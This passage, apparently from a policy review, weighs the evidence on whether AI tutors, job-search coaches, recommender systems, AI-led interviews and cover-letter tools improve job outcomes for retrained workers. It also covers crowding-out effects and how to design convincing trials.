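The 89 percent figure is weak evidence of Coach's effect. Per Scholas compared two ways of running the program but doesn't report assigning learners to them at random. More enthusiastic instructors could have both adopted the tool and taught better. Coach helps people prepare for a job search and doesn't teach cybersecurity, so it has no obvious way to raise exam results much. Per Scholas's usual rate was already about 80 percent, so a strong class could reach 89 percent without AI.

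Many learners said they were more comfortable asking career questions of an AI than of a person, and instructors said they spent less time preparing classes. Even if the coaching is no better, the staff time saved could let each human coach help more people. A larger study of AI job-search tools at Per Scholas is due to report in 2028, according to AIR's *Accelerating Careers Through AI* (2026).

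### Do employers value the certificate?

AIR reports that Per Scholas graduates with an exam-based certificate were about 72 percent more likely to find a job within four months than graduates without one. Some of that gap must come from differences in ability and motivation. But even if the certificate caused all of it, the tutor's effect on employment would be small. Suppose 40 percent of graduates without a certificate find a job in that time. Then about 69 percent of those with one do. If the tutor helps 10 more people out of every 100 earn the certificate, about three more people find a job.

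The largest experiment on online certificates took place on Coursera, a website that sells courses from universities and companies. In *The value of online credentials in the labor market*, Agrawal, Athey and Palikot (2022) tested an in-app message that encouraged people to add their certificate to LinkedIn. Everyone had already finished a course, so the experiment measures the value of displaying a certificate, not of the course itself. Among about 40,000 learners, the message raised the share who displayed a certificate by 17 percentage points. A year later, learners who got the message were 6 percent more likely to report a new job. The effect was larger for people whose profiles suggested weaker job prospects.

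These results suggest that employers notice online certificates, at least for people with little else to show. But if the whole effect came from the extra 17 percent who displayed one, the certificate would have raised their chance of a new job by about a third, which seems too large for one line on a profile. The researchers also learned about new jobs from LinkedIn, so the message may have led some people to update their whole profile and list jobs they would otherwise have left out.

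### AI skills on a résumé

OpenAI's plan to certify 10 million people assumes that employers will value proof of AI skills. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) tested this with 1,725 people who had hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States. Participants chose whom to interview from pairs of invented résumés for a software engineer, a graphic designer or an office assistant. Listing AI skills made a candidate 8 to 15 percentage points more likely to be chosen. It also made up for much of the penalty for being older. A 60-year-old applicant for a software job was chosen over a 32-year-old only about 38 percent of the time without AI skills, but 44 to 50 percent of the time with a company or university certificate in AI.

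The certificates added little, as candidates who simply described their AI skills did almost as well as those with a certificate from a university, a technology company or LinkedIn. Stephany and colleagues' figures don't support the exception they make for office assistants without a degree, for whom they think formal certificates matter a good deal. For this group, a university certificate multiplied the odds of an interview by about 2.8 and an uncertified claim by about 2.5, a difference well within chance. Certificates from companies and LinkedIn raised the odds less than an uncertified claim did, by factors of about 1.9 and 1.8.

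The finding on uncertified skills should also be read with caution, because those résumés described using AI in earlier jobs, which is better evidence than a claim alone. Someone who has just finished a course and never used AI at work can't include that on a résumé.

The experiment, which Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded, probably overstates how much AI skills help. The recruiters weren't filling a real job, and they chose between two candidates who differed in only a few ways, so AI skills stood out. In real hiring, a recruiter may skim a hundred résumés in an afternoon.

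Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) found much less when they tested real employers in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*. They answered 1,185 British job advertisements with invented résumés, adding advanced AI qualifications to some at random. The qualifications had no clear effect on callbacks overall, though they seemed to help in engineering and marketing. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If 15 percent of applications got a callback, chance alone would typically produce a gap of two percentage points between the groups. The trial also took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, so employers may value these skills more now. Even so, the two experiments give a trainee little reason to pay much for an AI certificate.

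### Outside exams

How people studied can also affect what employers think of their qualification. In an older experiment, *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues sent invented résumés to real vacancies. Résumés listing a business degree from a for-profit online college were 22 percent less likely to get a callback than those listing one from a public college that admits most applicants. The experiment can't separate the effect of studying online from that of attending a for-profit college, and employers have probably become more used to online study since the pandemic.

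Applicants with for-profit credentials also got fewer callbacks for health jobs, except where the job required an outside check of quality, such as a license. An employer who can rely on a licensing exam has less reason to care where the applicant studied. AI-taught courses are therefore likely to be most useful when they prepare people for an outside exam, such as the CompTIA test that everyone at Per Scholas takes. The exam also has to lead to a job that pays well, unlike the nursing assistant jobs in the federal career pathways trials.

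## Can AI matching and advice get people into better jobs?

A credential helps only if its holder gets hired, and training programs seem to lose the most people at the hiring stage. Software can coach jobseekers or suggest occupations, employers and vacancies. In the largest trials, coaching had no effect on employment and recommendations had very small effects. Some groups, such as people who had been out of work for years, may have gained much more. Few of the trials measured pay, so they are better evidence of whether people found jobs than of whether the jobs were good.

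### Coaching by software

The largest trial of automated coaching tested Bob Emploi, a free French website that the nonprofit Bayes Impact launched in 2016. The site used data from the public employment agency to advise each user on which sectors and places to target. It also offered step-by-step plans, reminders, encouragement and interview tips, but didn't list jobs.

Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2022), in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, studied 212,277 people who had been registered as unemployed for less than a year. In 2017 they randomly chose 56 percent to receive three emails about the website and an invitation to an information session at their local agency. About 27 percent of those invited opened an account or went to a session, compared with 0.2 percent of the control group.

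Over the next 18 months, the two groups did equally well on every measure of employment. The trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share of people who found any work, or a reduction of more than two days in the average time unemployed. Even if the whole effect came from the 27 percent who responded, the site shortened their unemployment by no more than about a week on average.

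The invitation slightly changed how people searched. People who got it were a little more likely to ask their contacts for help and to follow up on applications, and 2.4 percentage points more likely to meet their caseworker. They didn't search for more hours or consider a wider range of jobs. They felt better supported but slightly less motivated. In the control group, 69 percent had been too optimistic about how soon they would find work. The site gave each user an assessment of their prospects, but this didn't make their expectations more realistic.

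Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* that such sites may need to combine coaching with specific job recommendations. Alternatively, the coaching may not have been good enough. Bob Emploi came years before chatbots that can hold an open conversation, and a modern AI coach might do better.

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested a coach of this kind called Leon, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They asked 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals for the coming month. One group typed in their goals without help. Another first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their background and priorities. The third discussed the same topics with Leon for about 22 minutes.

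Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.02 without help, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.45 with Leon. Leon's lead over no help is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the written questions could easily be due to chance. Only 323 of the 517 people passed the attention checks and came back for the second survey, although the three groups lost similar numbers of people between the two surveys.

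People who talked to Leon set much more specific goals and felt more accountable for them. Schimpf and colleagues think this accountability is the main thing a chatbot adds to a written exercise. But people who feel accountable to an app may also overstate their progress to it, and nobody checked what they had done. The participants already had jobs and the trial measured only progress toward goals, so we can't tell from it whether Leon would help an unemployed person get hired.

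Talking to an AI can also weaken people's commitment to their career plans. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial that Soh and colleagues ran first with students and then with a national online sample. Participants spent four days on career exercises, either talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o or writing in an online journal. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed. That might help a clerk whose occupation is disappearing, but harm a trainee halfway through a nursing course.

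### Suggesting other occupations

Many people look for the same kind of job they just lost, even if few such jobs are left. Software can suggest alternatives, with or without generative AI.

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2022), in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, added suggestions to a job-search site near Manchester in 2019. The jobseekers were in a program for people who were long-term unemployed or disabled. Those who had worked before had been unemployed for about five years on average, and more than half of all participants had a disability. When someone in the treatment group chose an occupation to search for, the site listed up to ten others. Some were occupations that people in the chosen one often move into, according to British surveys, and others needed similar skills. The site also listed 18 occupations that had many vacancies and required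 no qualifications. The person's next search included the suggestions unless they removed them.

Of the 1,394 participants, 800 searched on the site at least once. Among these, the suggestions raised the share who found a job lasting six months or more by 3 to 5 percentage points, from 16 percent in the control group after ten months. The share who had earned at least £3,415 within nine months rose by about 3 points, from 8 percent. Chance alone would produce gains this large up to one time in ten if the suggestions had no effect. Among all 1,394 participants, the gains were slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

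Leaving out people who never searched is more defensible here than in most trials, because the site looked the same to everyone until they searched, so the suggestions couldn't have influenced who searched. But 800 people is a small sample for an effect of this size. All the benefit seems to have gone to people unemployed for more than 18 months, whose chance of finding a stable job rose by about 7 percentage points. The Dutch trial of online buddies had a similar pattern, which makes it more believable that advice helps most after a person's own search has failed for a while.

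These jobs weren't necessarily good ones. The £3,415 threshold equals six months' pay for 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, and about half of the stable jobs people found were in the 18 occupations that need no qualifications. Such a job is a real improvement for someone who has been out of work for five years, but it wouldn't replace a displaced worker's old salary. The advice was very cheap, though. Belot and colleagues compare it with an in-person program in Geneva that had a similar effect in its first year but cost about 1,000 Swiss francs a month for each extra participant during the first six months.

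*Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience* (Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari, 2025) describes a Swiss trial that tested whether software should base its job suggestions on a person's last job or on their abilities. The researchers recruited 1,264 jobseekers in Zurich, whose average age was 45. Everyone took an online test of 12 skills and traits, such as reading comprehension, memory and tolerance of stress. The researchers then compared each person's results with a US database that rates how much of each skill an occupation requires.

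They measured fit as a distance, squaring the gap between the person and the occupation on each skill, adding up the squares and taking the square root. In an invented example with only two skills, suppose Maria scores 5 for reading and 2 for stress tolerance. A job that needs 5 and 3 is at a distance of √(0 + 1) = 1, and one that needs 3 and 5 is at √(4 + 9), or about 3.6, so the site would list the first job higher.

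One group got suggestions based on these test scores. For another group, the software used the requirements of the person's previous occupation instead. For both groups, half of the formula compared other features of the old and new occupations, such as the education they require. The control group could search the same vacancies but got no suggestions.

On average, neither kind of suggestion clearly helped. Over eight months, the control group spent 5.6 months unemployed, and the other two groups spent about 0.2 months less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About half of the participants never clicked on a vacancy.

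The test-based suggestions did seem to help people who had little experience in their last job and whose skills had fitted it poorly. They were unemployed for 1.4 months less than similar people in the control group, who averaged 5.5 months. That makes sense, since these people had the most to gain from changing occupation and little experience to lose. But there were only 112 of them across three groups, or about 37 per group. The result held up after the researchers corrected for testing several groups only because they accepted that up to one in five such findings might be false.

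More than four-fifths of the participants had at least four years' experience in their last job, as most displaced workers do. The test-based suggestions didn't help them find work noticeably faster. Those whose skills had fitted the old job poorly were more likely to move to a different broad type of occupation if they got the suggestions. Bächli and colleagues had no data on individual wages, so they couldn't tell whether these people were better off.

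### Suggesting employers

Recommending a particular employer is more direct, because the jobseeker can apply the same day. France's public employment agency runs La Bonne Boîte (roughly, "the right firm"), a site that uses past hiring records to predict which workplaces will hire soon, including those that haven't advertised a vacancy.

*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which the agency emailed about 530,000 jobseekers in late 2019 with links to a few of these workplaces. Another 270,000 people formed the control group. The researchers built a model to choose which of about 40,000 workplaces to recommend to each person. It favored workplaces that were likely to hire and close to the person's occupation, and avoided sending too many people to the same one.

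Applications to workplaces the model recommended were 2.7 times as likely to lead to a hire as applications spread evenly across all the workplaces on the site would have been (one in 143, compared with one in 386). Yet the emails had no clear effect on the share of people who found a job within four months, which was 19 percent. The estimated increase in the share who found a short-term job was 0.14 percentage points, or about 1 percent, and could be due to chance.

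Low take-up explains most of the difference. A quarter of the people who got the emails clicked on a link, but they applied to only 7.3 percent of the recommended workplaces, and the researchers estimate that they would have applied to 6.2 percent without the emails. The table shows what these rates would mean for 1,000 people who each get four recommendations, assuming a constant success rate of one in 143 applications.

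| | Share of recommended workplaces people apply to | Applications | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email | 6.2% | 248 | 1.7 |
| Email, as in the trial | 7.3% | 292 | 2.0 |
| Email, if people applied to a quarter | 25% | 1,000 | 7.0 |
| Email, if people applied to all | 100% | 4,000 | 28.0 |

The email leads to 0.3 extra hires per 1,000 people, about 190 of whom would have found a job anyway. The gain appears somewhat larger in actual hiring records, at about one extra short-term hire at workplaces on the site per 1,000 people. Some people got up to eight recommendations, and the emails may also have led people to use the site more.

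Persuading more people to apply would help, but each application has less than a 1 percent chance of success. Even if people had applied to a quarter of the recommended workplaces, only about five more people per 1,000 would have found a job. The last row is too optimistic, because a workplace with a few openings can't hire everyone who applies.

The 2.7 figure compares recommended workplaces with the average workplace on the site, not with the ones jobseekers would have chosen themselves. The success rates also depend on a survey with a response rate of only 26 percent. If active jobseekers were more likely to reply, the survey overstates how often people applied, and the true success rate per application is higher than estimated.

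The trial still shows that software can give jobseekers useful information they lack. Applications were more than three times as successful at workplaces with above-average predicted hiring, but people were hardly more likely to apply there. Applications also succeeded 1.5 times as often in a person's own occupation as in a neighboring one, so software that suggests a change of occupation sends people to employers who are less likely to want them. A short course with a trusted certificate might reduce that disadvantage, so matching and training may work better together than separately, but neither French trial tested the combination.

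A Swedish trial recommended vacancies instead of workplaces, and its effect was similarly small. Le Barbanchon's *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?* describes 59 million recommendations on the country's largest online job board, based on each person's earlier clicks. People who got the recommendations were more likely to click on those vacancies and apply, and their employment was 0.6 percent higher. If half of them would have found work anyway, that is about three more people in work per 1,000. A gain this small can still be worthwhile because another recommendation costs almost nothing to send, but it would hardly affect any one person's prospects.

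### What makes a recommendation good?

A site can recommend the jobs a person would like most, the jobs they are most likely to get, or the jobs they are most likely to apply for. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that none of these is the right goal. In their simple model of job search, applying takes effort and rejection hurts, and the value of seeing a vacancy is roughly the chance that an application succeeds multiplied by how much better the job is than continuing to search. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers.

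| Vacancy | Gain over continuing to search | Chance of being hired | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager at a well-known firm | $10,000 | 1% | $100 |
| Temporary warehouse job | $1,000 | 6% | $60 |
| Office coordinator | $5,000 | 4% | $200 |

A job site would put the manager's job first if it ranked jobs by how much people want them, and the warehouse job first if it ranked them by the chance of being hired. The office job is the best choice, though it comes first in neither ranking.

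Past applications are a better guide than either measure alone, because people consider both when deciding whether to apply. But an application shows only that a job seemed worth the effort of applying, not how much the person stood to gain. Software trained to predict applications may therefore rank a job that barely seemed worth applying for above one that would have made a large difference.

Bied and colleagues tested these ideas in two experiments with the French employment agency. The first compared an algorithm based on people's stated preferences, one that predicted hiring, and combinations of the two. People responded better to the combinations. The second added an algorithm that predicted applications and another that approximated the model's ideal ranking. Both got many more clicks and applications than the original two. By the researchers' own measure of benefit to jobseekers,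 the approximate ideal ranking did best, only slightly ahead of the algorithm that predicted applications.

That is good news for developers, who have much more data on applications than on who gets hired. But everyone in these experiments got some kind of recommendations, so the experiments can't show whether any version gets more people into work. The researchers also measured benefit using their own model, which assumes, for example, that people know their chance of being hired when they decide whether to apply.

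Suggesting a well-chosen job may also be the wrong kind of help. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Bruno Crépon, Aurélien Frot and Christophe Gaillac focus on pessimists, people who underestimate their chances of finding work, see little point in searching harder, and would accept low pay. They used earlier surveys to predict who was pessimistic, and tested two kinds of message in a trial with 52,465 French jobseekers. One suggested similar occupations. The other, written for pessimists, encouraged them to search more and aim for better-paid jobs in the occupations they already had in mind, and told them what pay was realistic.

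The encouragement led pessimists to search for 0.9 hours more a week and raised the lowest pay they would accept by 1.9 percent. The share who found work rose by 2.9 percentage points among those who had been searching least. The share who got a job paying more than their original minimum rose by 5.3 points among those who had been willing to accept the least pay. This is some of the best evidence that a digital message can lead to better jobs as well as more jobs. Both gains are for subgroups, though the researchers had predicted which ones.

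By contrast, suggesting occupations to people with realistic or optimistic views raised their applications to advertised jobs by 11 percent but didn't measurably improve their chances of finding work. Counting only applications would have made the suggestions look successful.

Encouraging everyone to aim higher would be a mistake. Most of the control group in the Bob Emploi trial were already too optimistic. Crépon and colleagues also cite a German trial in which information about typical wages led jobseekers to hold out for higher pay and take longer to find work. The French trial may have avoided this by sending the message only to people the software had identified as pessimists.

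### When an AI does the interview

Software can also change how employers choose among applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment company hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, human recruiters reviewed the interview and decided whom to hire.

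Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get a job offer, and those hired were just as productive. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes an earlier summary of the same trial, which reports that 18 percent more applicants started work and 17 percent more were still there after 30 days. Since the two figures are so close, people hired through AI interviews left at about the same rate as others in the first month.

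Recruiters surveyed beforehand had expected the AI to do worse. Jabarian and Henkel's explanation is that human interviewers vary in what they ask. One asks about an applicant's experience with angry customers, and another forgets to. The AI covered the same topics more consistently while still reacting to the answers, so recruiters had more relevant information. According to Chicago Booth Review, applicants also spoke more clearly to the AI and gave fewer vague answers.

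The AI interviews also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7 percent of them and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Even so, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

A more consistent interview could help people who have just retrained by letting them show skills that don't appear in their work history. This is still a guess, and the trial covered entry-level call center jobs, which companies often fill in large numbers. An employer with one opening for a network technician will hire only one person, however good the interviews are.

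Letting applicants choose their interviewer may also hurt newcomers. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up research which found that choice helped employers and highly skilled applicants, but left less experienced applicants worse off than when the employer assigned the interviewer. Most people who change occupation start out as less experienced applicants.

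## Would the gains survive if millions were helped at once?

Nearly every trial described so far helped a small share of the people looking for work and measured the gain by comparing them with the rest. That comparison can mislead when both groups want the same jobs, because a person who got help may take a job that another jobseeker would have got. Economists call this crowding out.

### Ten jobseekers and five openings

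Suppose a town has ten equally qualified jobseekers and five openings, so each person has an even chance of getting a job. A program coaches five of them, and four of those five get jobs. That leaves one opening for the five people without a coach. A randomized trial would measure a gain of 60 percentage points, because 80 percent of the coached group found work and only 20 percent of the control group did. But five people in the town have jobs, the same number as without the program. Half of the measured gain comes from the control group's chances falling from 50 to 20 percent. If the program coached all ten, each person would again have an even chance, the same as without it.

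Help can also increase the number of people working. Suppose two of the five openings are for nurses and nobody in town has a license, so employers can fill only three. If two of the jobseekers train as nurses, five people work instead of three. The other eight benefit too, because eight people now compete for the other three openings, down from ten. Better matches can also add work. An employer who finds a suitable person in two weeks instead of six gains a month of work, and one who keeps finding good applicants may hire more of them.

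Coaching and job-search help mostly change who gets existing openings, so they should crowd out other job seekers more than training for an occupation short of workers would. The experiments that measured crowding out directly all tested job-search help, so they give more reason to worry about AI coaches and matching tools than about AI tutors.

### Counseling in 235 French areas

To measure crowding out, researchers need places where nobody got help. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) covers 235 local labor markets in ten French regions. The researchers randomly chose what share of eligible jobseekers in each market would be offered intensive counseling: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then used a lottery to choose which jobseekers in each market would get the offer.

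The nearly 30,000 participants were mostly in their mid-twenties, had at least a two-year degree, and had gone at least six months without stable work. Private firms did the counseling, and the government paid them up to €2,100 per person, mainly for placing people in jobs that lasted. According to J-PAL, only 35 percent of those offered the service enrolled, perhaps because nearly half of participants already had a job of some kind.

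After eight months, people offered counseling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than others in the same area. In an ordinary trial, that would have counted as a success. But the others in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas with no program. Compared with people in areas with no program, those offered counseling gained only 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. By twelve months, even the gap within areas had disappeared.

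Low take-up made the result worse. If the offer had no direct effect on people who ignored it, the 2.5 points work out to about 7 points for each person who enrolled. But enrollees also faced the stiffer competition, so their net gain was about 5 points. The 65 percent who didn't enroll faced the same competition but got no help, and they lost about 2 points. So the average gain across everyone offered counseling was 0.4 points. An AI coach that most people ignore could produce the same pattern if it worked well for the few who used it.

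The losses were largest where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive markets, people who weren't offered the program were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas with no program. This casts some doubt on an encouraging finding in the international synthesis by Card and colleagues, that programs had larger effects in recessions. When openings are few, a coached applicant is more likely to take a job that someone in the control group would have gotten, so the measured gap between the groups grows even if no more people find work overall.

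The trial measured job losses only among eligible young graduates. If some counseled graduates took jobs that older workers or people without degrees would otherwise have gotten, the program's true effect was worse than measured. But the estimate of the measured losses comes from comparing areas, which is much less precise than comparing people within an area.

A Danish study by Gautier, Muller and colleagues, *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, points the same way. After some regions introduced a program for unemployed workers, jobseekers there who weren't in it found work more slowly than jobseekers in other regions. The study estimated that a national version would leave the country worse off, although a standard cost-benefit calculation would have recommended it.

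### When everyone gets the same advice

The best test of what happens when online advice spreads also took place in Denmark. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) added a panel to the public job site, which people on unemployment benefits must visit at least once a week. The trial covered all 92,098 people drawing those benefits in March 2019.

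One group of jobseekers saw how many vacancies there were within 50 kilometers in the occupations they had listed. A second group saw up to three alternative occupations that unemployed people from their field had often moved into. A third group saw both, and the control group saw only general information about the site. Nobody got advice in ten of Denmark's 98 municipalities, while 60 percent of jobseekers got it in 44 municipalities and 90 percent got it in the other 44. Because people look for work across municipal borders, the researchers calculated the share of people with advice in each municipality and its neighbors combined.

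A simple comparison of everyone with and without advice showed little effect. Over a year, the vacancy counts raised earnings by about 2 percent, and the suggested occupations made no clear difference. The results were different when split by area.

| Share of local jobseekers who got advice | Gain in yearly earnings from vacancy counts | Gain in yearly earnings from suggested occupations |
|---|---|---|
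| Under 50% | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| 50–75% | 2.1% | About zero |
| Over 75% | None | None |

Working hours followed the same pattern, rising about 9.5 percent in the areas where the fewest people got advice. This is partly because people who got advice in those areas applied to occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy than the ones the control group applied to. That advantage disappeared where many people got advice, because they were competing with one another.

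In Denmark, people who got no advice didn't lose out, unlike in France. If anything, they earned slightly more where more of their neighbors got advice, probably because the advice had led those neighbors to other occupations. The French counseling seems to have made people stronger competitors for the same jobs that people without it wanted.

The 8.5 percent figure is probably too high. At least 60 percent of jobseekers received advice in every municipality except the ten that had none, so the areas where fewer than half received it must all lie in or next to those ten. The largest gains therefore come from a small part of the sample. The advice also raised the share of applications going to the suggested occupations only from 26.5 to 27.1 percent, averaged across all areas, which is a small change to produce such a large rise in pay. In a summary for IZA World of Labor, the researchers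 put the gain at "more than 5%". The fading of the gain is more believable than its exact size, because it appears for both kinds of advice and fits the applications data.

Tailored advice is especially prone to this problem because similar people get similar answers. The Danish site drew its suggestions from a list of the five most common moves out of each occupation. Suppose 200 laid-off bank clerks in one city each see that former clerks often become dental receptionists, and there are ten such openings. The suggestion is excellent advice if only five clerks see it, but if all 200 apply, 190 will have wasted an application. Human counselors know different employers and have different hunches, so their clients apply to a wider range of jobs. A single national system, or one popular chatbot, could easily direct everyone to the same jobs.

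Software can reduce the problem if its designers plan for it. The French model from the previous section avoided recommending the same workplace to too many people. Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice only to those who gain most from it. Suggested occupations mainly helped people whose own fields had few openings, whose working hours rose about four times as much as other people's. This fits the British trial by Belot and colleagues, where suggestions helped people who had been out of work longest. But spreading people out helps only while there are uncrowded openings.

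### When everyone has a good cover letter

Tools that help people write applications may also lose value as they spread. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment on an online labor market with nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom got software, not generative AI, that helped with their résumés. Employers hired those jobseekers 8 percent more often and at 10 percent higher wages, and were no less satisfied with them. The résumés had fewer errors and were easier to read, which may have helped employers see what people could do. But users and non-users were competing on the same site, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how many of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers.

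Generative AI goes further because it can write the whole application. A cover letter tailored to the job has long been useful evidence of an applicant's quality because it takes effort to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from Freelancer.com, a site where clients hire people for short online jobs. Before large language models, a noticeably more tailored proposal improved a coder's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Afterward, this advantage shrank sharply, and tailored proposals no longer predicted who would finish the job successfully.

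*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site when it introduced a one-click cover-letter writer for paying members in April 2023. Members who got the tool sent more tailored letters and received 5.2 percent more replies from clients, although the increase in replies didn't hold up in every analysis. Across the site, the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52 percent, including for letters written without the tool. The total number of hires didn't change. Like coaching in the town with five openings, the tool may have helped individual users without putting more people in work.

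Clients relied more on evidence that was harder to fake. The link between replies and a freelancer's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, grew 22 percent stronger. That could hurt newly retrained people, who have no history in their new occupation. A certificate from a supervised exam is also hard to fake, so it might become more valuable, though neither study tested this.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by simulating a market in which written applications carried no information. Clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, and average wages fell by 5 percent. That is a worst case, and Cui and colleagues found no change in wages in the first five months. Both studies cover freelance work, where a client may get dozens of bids within minutes and rarely meets the applicant. An employer hiring a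 nurse, for example, relies much less on a cover letter.

Some economists are less pessimistic. Bo Cowgill, discussing his research in empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that AI can make applicants look alike or make the skilled ones stand out more, depending on who benefits most from using it.

### Fewer openings for beginners

The town example held the number of openings at five, but AI may be reducing openings, at least for people starting out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the rest. Together, these changes produce the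 19 percent gap mentioned earlier, up from 15 percent a year before.

Experienced workers had no such gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the economy. Most of the change came from companies hiring fewer young people, rather than from layoffs. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work.

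The evidence that AI caused this is suggestive at best. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some exposed occupations were following a different trend before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. A Brookings review of earlier studies notes that job postings in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, which fits rising interest rates better than AI. Another study in that review found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations. Still, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so they are a poor explanation for it.

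The data are less useful for judging retraining because they sort people by age rather than by experience in the occupation. A 45-year-old who has just qualified as a programmer is a beginner in that field but isn't in the group whose hiring fell. If employers now avoid beginners because AI can do simple tasks, career changers will struggle too. If they avoid people with little work experience of any kind, career changers may do better than new graduates.

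### When jobs go faster than people can move

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, November 2026) models a slow and a fast path of AI adoption, assuming that AI eventually takes over 35 percent of work tasks on both. Going from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. The number of jobs lost is the same in the end.

Displaced workers in the model have to retrain or otherwise move into new work, and only so many can do so each year because instructors, course places and counselors are limited. In the main scenario, the limit is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. The average person gets through in about nine and a half months when few people are waiting, but in about two years when 5 percent of the workforce is waiting. Those who get through enter the remaining occupations at around the same time, which pushes down wages there. Some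 people give up and leave the labor force, for instance by retiring early or claiming disability benefits.

On the slow path, 8 percent of displaced workers leave for good, a share Levy Yeyati set to match survey data. On the fast path, 26 percent do. With half the capacity, the shares rise to 24 percent on the slow path and 45 percent on the fast path. Each extra person displaced at the peak of the slow path also makes everyone else in the queue wait longer, which costs them a combined 1.3 years or so of average earnings. Doubling capacity cuts that to about 0.3 years.

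In American terms, about 4.5 million people a year can move into new work in the main scenario, while the fast path displaces almost 15 million a year at its peak. WIOA trained 37,119 displaced workers in the year to June 2025. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 4.5 million, because most people who lose a job find another without a public course, but the public training system is a very small part of the capacity the model assumes.

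These results depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. Levy Yeyati chose the capacity and the 35 percent share as scenarios rather than estimating them. The model also optimistically assumes that anyone who gets through the queue finds a job, though perhaps at a lower wage. A real labor market might not have that many openings.

Teaching is one of the bottlenecks AI could ease. An AI tutor that serves 10,000 learners as easily as 100 would add capacity much faster than colleges can hire instructors, and the model gives a reason to value this even if the tutor teaches no better than a person. But the model's limit is on how many people move into new work, not how many finish a course. Scarce clinical placements, licensing and employers' reluctance to hire beginners would still hold people back.

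Pay would also fall as people crowded into the same occupations. Under the model's assumptions, a 10 percent increase in the number of workers in the occupations people move into would lower wages there by about 6 percent. Someone who already earned $36,000 in one of them would lose about $2,200 a year, more than twice what an average offer of training adds to a trainee's pay. This has been a minor concern for sector programs, because they choose fields that are short of workers and graduate fairly few people, but it would matter for programs a hundred times the size.

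Retraining can help with mass job loss to the extent that employers have openings they can't fill. A former clerk can become a nurse where hospitals need nurses, which also leaves one fewer person competing for clerical work. If employers want fewer workers in total, more training mainly changes who gets the jobs. That won't lower unemployment, but it can still be worth paying for, for example to keep the same people from being out of work for years.

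In that case, displaced workers also need income while they wait for openings. Work Shift reports that Roodman and Massenkoff think help modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance is worth considering for people who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI. Their main reason is that it gives people time to recover, so that losing an occupation doesn't lead to something worse.

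## What would a convincing trial look like?

No trial has yet reported whether an AI tutor raises the pay of adults training for a job. Finding out would require a larger and longer trial than the pilots now running. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) report in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* that fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 5,000 job training programs in the United States have been tested in a trial.

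### Matching the comparison to the claim

Supporters of AI in retraining make several different claims, and each needs its own control group.

| Claim | Lottery winners get | Control group gets |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves a program | The program plus the AI tool | The same program without the tool |
| AI can replace some of the staff | The program with AI doing part of the teaching or advising | The same program with staff doing all of it |
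| AI helps people who are in no program | The AI tool | Whatever help they would normally find |

A trial that compares an AI-taught course with no course can't show what the AI added. The trial of the Nigerian after-school program had this problem.

Researchers can't keep the control group from using general chatbots, so they should ask both groups which AI tools they use. If 40 percent of the control group already ask a chatbot for career advice, the trial partly measures how much better the specialized coach is than a free chatbot, and the gain will probably be small.

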